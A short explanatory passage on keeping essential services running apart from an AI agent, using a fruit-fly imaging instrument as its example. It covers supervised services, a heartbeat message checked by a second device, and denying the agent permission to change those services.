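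A runner on the same computer can still fail along with everything else. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) gives an example from the construction of a laboratory instrument that photographs fruit flies. Someone stopped a service during unrelated work, which also stopped the camera, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. The developers then gave the camera its own supervised service and had the instrument send a regular message that it was still working. If the message doesn't arrive, the researcher knows something is wrong, even if the agent and the whole computer are down.

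The instrument later ran for 26 days. The agent was logged out for 11 of them, but the camera kept taking pictures because it didn't depend on the agent. The owner of a home server can set it up the same way, with ordinary programs running the essential services and a second device checking for the message. The agent can then fail without stopping the services, as long as it doesn't have permission to change them.
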